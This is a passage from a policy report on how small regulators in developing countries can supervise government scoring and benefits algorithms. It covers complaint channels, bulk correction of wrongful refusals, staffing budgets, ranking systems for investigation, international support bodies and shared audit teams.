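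Sharing the work creates a risk that each body will send the complainant to another. The bodies should agree in writing that whichever one receives a complaint must forward it within five working days and tell the complainant who has it.

### Redress without a lawyer or the internet

Mtshali could only keep reapplying for her grant. A ministry that wants to avoid this has to design the whole process, from refusing an application to correcting a wrong refusal.

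The first step is a notice in the applicant's own language, which could read: "We refused your food card because our records say you own a car, registration 4821. If this is wrong, tell any post office or call this free number by 30 March. You do not need a lawyer." The ministry should also send it as a voice message, since many applicants have difficulty reading. With this notice, Bismillah Bee could have shown on the first day that the car was someone else's.

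Continuing existing payments during a review costs little if the review is quick. Suppose a ministry decides to stop a grant of US$10 a month for 10,000 families and 4,000 of them object. Even if every objection fails, continuing their payments costs US$40,000 if reviews take a month and US$480,000 if they take a year. The finance ministry therefore has a reason to want quick decisions, whereas it would save money by delaying if payments stopped at once. Some people will object only to keep the money for another month, but a ministry can accept that loss and recover payments only from those who lied. First-time applicants have no payment to continue, so they should receive arrears from the date of their application if they win.

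People with complaints also need somewhere to go. South Africa's regulator lists its lack of a call centre, waiting rooms and regional offices among its weaknesses. It plans to design a model for provincial offices in 2026/27, consult on it the next year and identify pilot sites in 2028/29. Kenya's authority already has eight regional offices, but its awareness programme reached only 22 of 47 counties because money ran short.

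A cheaper option is to use existing counters in places such as post offices and clinics. If 100 of them each need US$50 of training and US$20 a month for a phone and forms, the first year costs US$29,000, about one official's salary. The clerk only has to record the objection and give a dated receipt. Community organisations should be able to file objections too, because some people will not complain at an office run by the ministry that refused them.

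Private companies need a similar rule. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024) explain in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that people who complain to a multinational's regional office often reach sales or operations staff, while the teams responsible for harmful algorithms work at headquarters, often in the United States. A regulator should therefore ask each company for a contact address and the name of a person in the country who can reverse a decision.

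A deadline works only if missing it has a consequence. If the ministry doesn't answer an objection within 15 working days, the objection should be treated as successful until the ministry answers. Officials may then reject every objection just before the deadline. The regulator can detect this by comparing how often each district changes a decision after an objection and by reading a small sample of the rejections.

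### Correcting everyone with the same error

In Telangana, each family that lost its food card had to apply for a new check, even though a faulty database match or a bad rule produces the same mistake in many cases. By July 2022 the state had yet to decide more than half of the applications, and families that never applied got no check.

A regulator that finds such a cause should be able to order the ministry to identify everyone affected, restore their payments and pay arrears, whether or not they complained. Suppose 12,000 families lost a grant because the software matched them to car owners by name without comparing addresses. Reviewing each file for half an hour would take 6,000 hours, nearly a year's work for four officials. Staff could instead find all the families in a day or two by searching the database, and the ministry could restore their payments before rechecking anyone.

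In 2020, Australia's government agreed to refund 470,000 welfare debts, worth A$721 million, that it had calculated using averaged income figures. The refunds went to people who had never challenged their debts, but they came only after years of complaints and lawsuits.

A bulk correction can also harm many people if the new rule is wrong. A sensible safeguard is to let a ministry restore or increase payments for a whole group at once, but require it to notify each person and review their case before reducing or ending their payments.

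### A year's work for an office of ten

Suppose a small country has 200 public systems on its register and assigns ten people to supervise them. After holidays, illness and training, each person has about 200 working days a year. The head and an administrator spend theirs on management, parliament and the budget, which leaves the other eight about 1,600 days for casework.

| Task | Days each | Number a year | Total days |
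|---|---|---|---|
| Screen a system from its register entry and a short questionnaire | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Assess its documents and error figures, and interview its staff | 5 | 40 | 200 |
| Investigate it with outcome data and visits | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Read a complaint, then refer or group it | 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Check whether a body has obeyed an order | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Urgent cases and court work | – | – | 200 |

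The assessments are allotted twice as much time as the light assessments Eticas carried out with GIZ, because these systems can deprive people of food or freedom. Salaries would cost US$300,000. Interviewers and statisticians for the five investigations would cost another US$200,000, and rent, travel and lawyers would cost US$100,000. The total of US$600,000 is less than a tenth of what Kenya's authority receives.

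Complaints are the weak point of this plan. If 2,000 arrived instead of 1,000, roughly Kenya's number, reading them would take another 500 days, as many as the office has for investigations and follow-up combined. The office therefore has to group complaints by cause from the start. If 300 people report the same wrong match, it should open one case and seek one order. It also cannot decide individual benefits claims, so the ministry's reviewers must do that. The office should step in when they are late or keep making the same mistake.

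### Choosing what to investigate

South Africa's regulator often concentrates on the larger incidents, according to a privacy lawyer whom Mawson interviewed. This is reasonable, but size alone is a poor guide to harm. Regulators can make a better first ranking by multiplying the number of people a system probably treats wrongly in a year by a severity score, from 1 for an inconvenience to 10 for hunger, prison or the loss of a child. The figures in the table are invented, except that the first row follows from the sample register entry for a food grant, in which a test of 2,000 applicants found 280 wrongly left out. At that rate, 56,000 of 400,000 applicants would be wrongly left out.

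| System | People wrongly treated | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food grant formula | 56,000 | 7 | 392,000 |
| Loan scoring by a state bank | 15,000 | 2 | 30,000 |
| School admissions | 8,000 | 3 | 24,000 |
| Police face search | 1,200 | 8 | 9,600 |
| Refugee food registry | 900 | 10 | 9,000 |

If the office investigated only the top three, it would never reach the refugees, even though a mistake hurts them most. It could use the ranking for three of its five investigations and reserve the fourth for a system that affects people who seldom complain, such as refugees or people without papers. It could draw the fifth at random from all 200 systems, so that no ministry can be sure it will escape investigation. If a ministry has no error figures, the office should assume a high error rate until the ministry measures it, so that ministries can't lower their scores by not testing.

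The office should also decide in advance how it will respond to bad findings. It can give the ministry 20 working days to correct the problem, then order a halt to new refusals and ask the finance ministry to withhold the supplier's next payment. It should go to court only when these steps fail, because one long case could use up all 200 reserve days. A growing number of inspections and workshops, with no record of any decision they changed, is a warning sign that the office is failing.

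### What regional and UN bodies provide

Small offices can borrow some of what they lack, though international bodies mostly offer advice and documents.

| Source | What a regulator can get from it | Delivered by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| African Union's Continental AI Strategy | Shared aims to cite when asking for money or a law | Adopted in July 2024 for all 55 member states |
| ASEAN's AI governance guide | A voluntary guide with a risk assessment template | Guide in 2024, supplement on generative AI in 2025 |
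| UNESCO's readiness assessment | A questionnaire and experts who help write a country report | Work in more than 60 countries, at different stages |
| UNDP's country assessments | Advisers and help with strategies | AI-related work in more than 50 countries |
| UN scientific panel | Summaries of existing research | 40 members, in office since February 2026 |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | A meeting to exchange experience | First round in Geneva in July 2026 |

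The ASEAN template is probably the quickest to use, since an official could adapt it within days. But it is meant for organisations assessing their own systems, so a regulator would have to add error rates for each group and a way for people to object. The UNESCO and UNDP assessments can help a minister see what institutions the country lacks, but they are assessments of countries and don't measure how often a particular benefits formula is wrong. Galdon Clavell and Magaard suggest adding an audit of deployed systems to UNESCO's follow-up work. One audit at US$50,000 in each of 60 countries would cost US$3 million.

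In 2025 African governments announced a US$60 billion AI fund for infrastructure, talent and businesses, with nothing specifically for regulators. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General called for a US$3 billion global fund for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries. A tenth of one per cent of that amount would pay for the 60 audits, but the fund was still only a proposal when the South Centre described it in May.

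The UN's scientific panel, whose members the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2, is supposed to assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. It has no power to inspect a ministry's system, but its reports could give a regulator an authoritative summary to cite against a supplier's claims. For that, the panel would have to cover the ordinary scoring systems that governments use as well as the newest models.

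### Do AI safety institutes fill the gap?

Several governments have created AI safety institutes, public bodies that test AI models for dangerous abilities. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that these institutes, with average budgets of about US$10 million, study the most capable models and ignore systems already used to make decisions about people. By their count, only Kenya and Singapore represent the Global South in the institutes' international network.

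The mandates of the two best-known institutes support this criticism, since neither is responsible for checking welfare formulas, even in its own country. The British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, assigned it serious risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and crime, and said it would not focus on bias. The American centre, renamed a few months later, concentrates on similar threats to national security.

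The criticism does not fully apply to some of the other institutes. Kenya and Singapore took part in the joint tests of chatbot safeguards in ten languages, which matter to any clinic or ministry that offers a chatbot to the public. India's institute, set up in 2025, works through universities, and the government's wider AI programme funds research on bias and tools for auditing algorithms. This work is closer to what a regulator needs, but research funding does not give anyone the power to inspect Telangana's welfare database. A small office can reasonably borrow test questions and methods from these institutes, but it should expect to carry out its own inspections.

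### Sharing auditors between countries

Sequera Buzarquis calls for regional testing facilities led by universities, civil society and other institutions in developing countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard propose regional bodies to accredit auditors, and networks to share methods and language tests. Southern African states met in February 2026 to consider a similar idea, a joint bloc of data protection authorities, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa* (2026). Their main aim, however, was a stronger common voice in international meetings.

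Suppose five countries each contribute US$100,000 a year to a joint audit team. The US$500,000 could employ six auditors at US$40,000 each, pay for five household surveys at US$40,000 each, and leave US$60,000 for travel. Each country would get one full audit a year from people who have done several. A country on its own could hire one auditor and pay for one survey, but it would have nobody to check the auditor's work or replace her if a private company offered her more. A joint team would also notice when the same supplier has sold the same faulty system to three neighbouring countries.

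The main difficulty is legal, because a foreign auditor cannot demand a ministry's records. Sending data on poor families or refugees abroad would also create new dangers. The national regulator would therefore have to order access, issue any decision and keep the data in the country, where the joint team would do the analysis.

Medicines regulators in Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began assessing new medicines together in much this way in 2013, though each country still decides which to approve. Companies have a reason to cooperate with them because they cannot sell a medicine without approval, an advantage that AI auditors lack. A joint audit team would therefore work best for countries that already require a test before a ministry can use a system. Its members should also agree beforehand to publish every report, so that one embarrassed government cannot withhold findings that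 matter to the other four.

### The complaint from Southern civil society

Community organisations are often the first to know when a system fails, but many say that governments invite them to speak and then ignore them. Sequera Buzarquis writes that civil society groups could not join the negotiations at the AI summits in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, and calls their participation "largely symbolic". In *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?*, the Nepali campaigner Sidgel (2026) describes the Geneva Dialogue as useful and well attended by developing countries. But Sidgel found that these countries' circumstances got comparatively little attention, and that discussion of Indigenous communities and people with disabilities was limited.

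The South Centre gives a much more favourable account of New Delhi, which drew over half a million people and delegations from more than a hundred countries and international organisations. Both accounts can be true, because attendance does not show who influenced the text. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk* objects that the final declaration still relied on "industry-led voluntary measures". This supports the critics, but governments rejected binding rules for many reasons, including pressure from the United States. The critics are also participants who want more influence, and none of them traces particular proposals from submission to final text.

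The pattern is similar within countries. Adams and colleagues found working arrangements for civil society to take part in AI governance in only 36 of 135 countries. A government or UN body could answer the complaint at little expense by publishing each proposal it receives, whether it accepted the proposal, and why. The Dialogue's organisers could do this for the Geneva submissions before the next meeting, in New York in May 2027. A national office with ten staff could go further and let organisations of refugees, informal workers or Indigenous people choose the subject of the investigation it reserves for people who seldom complain.
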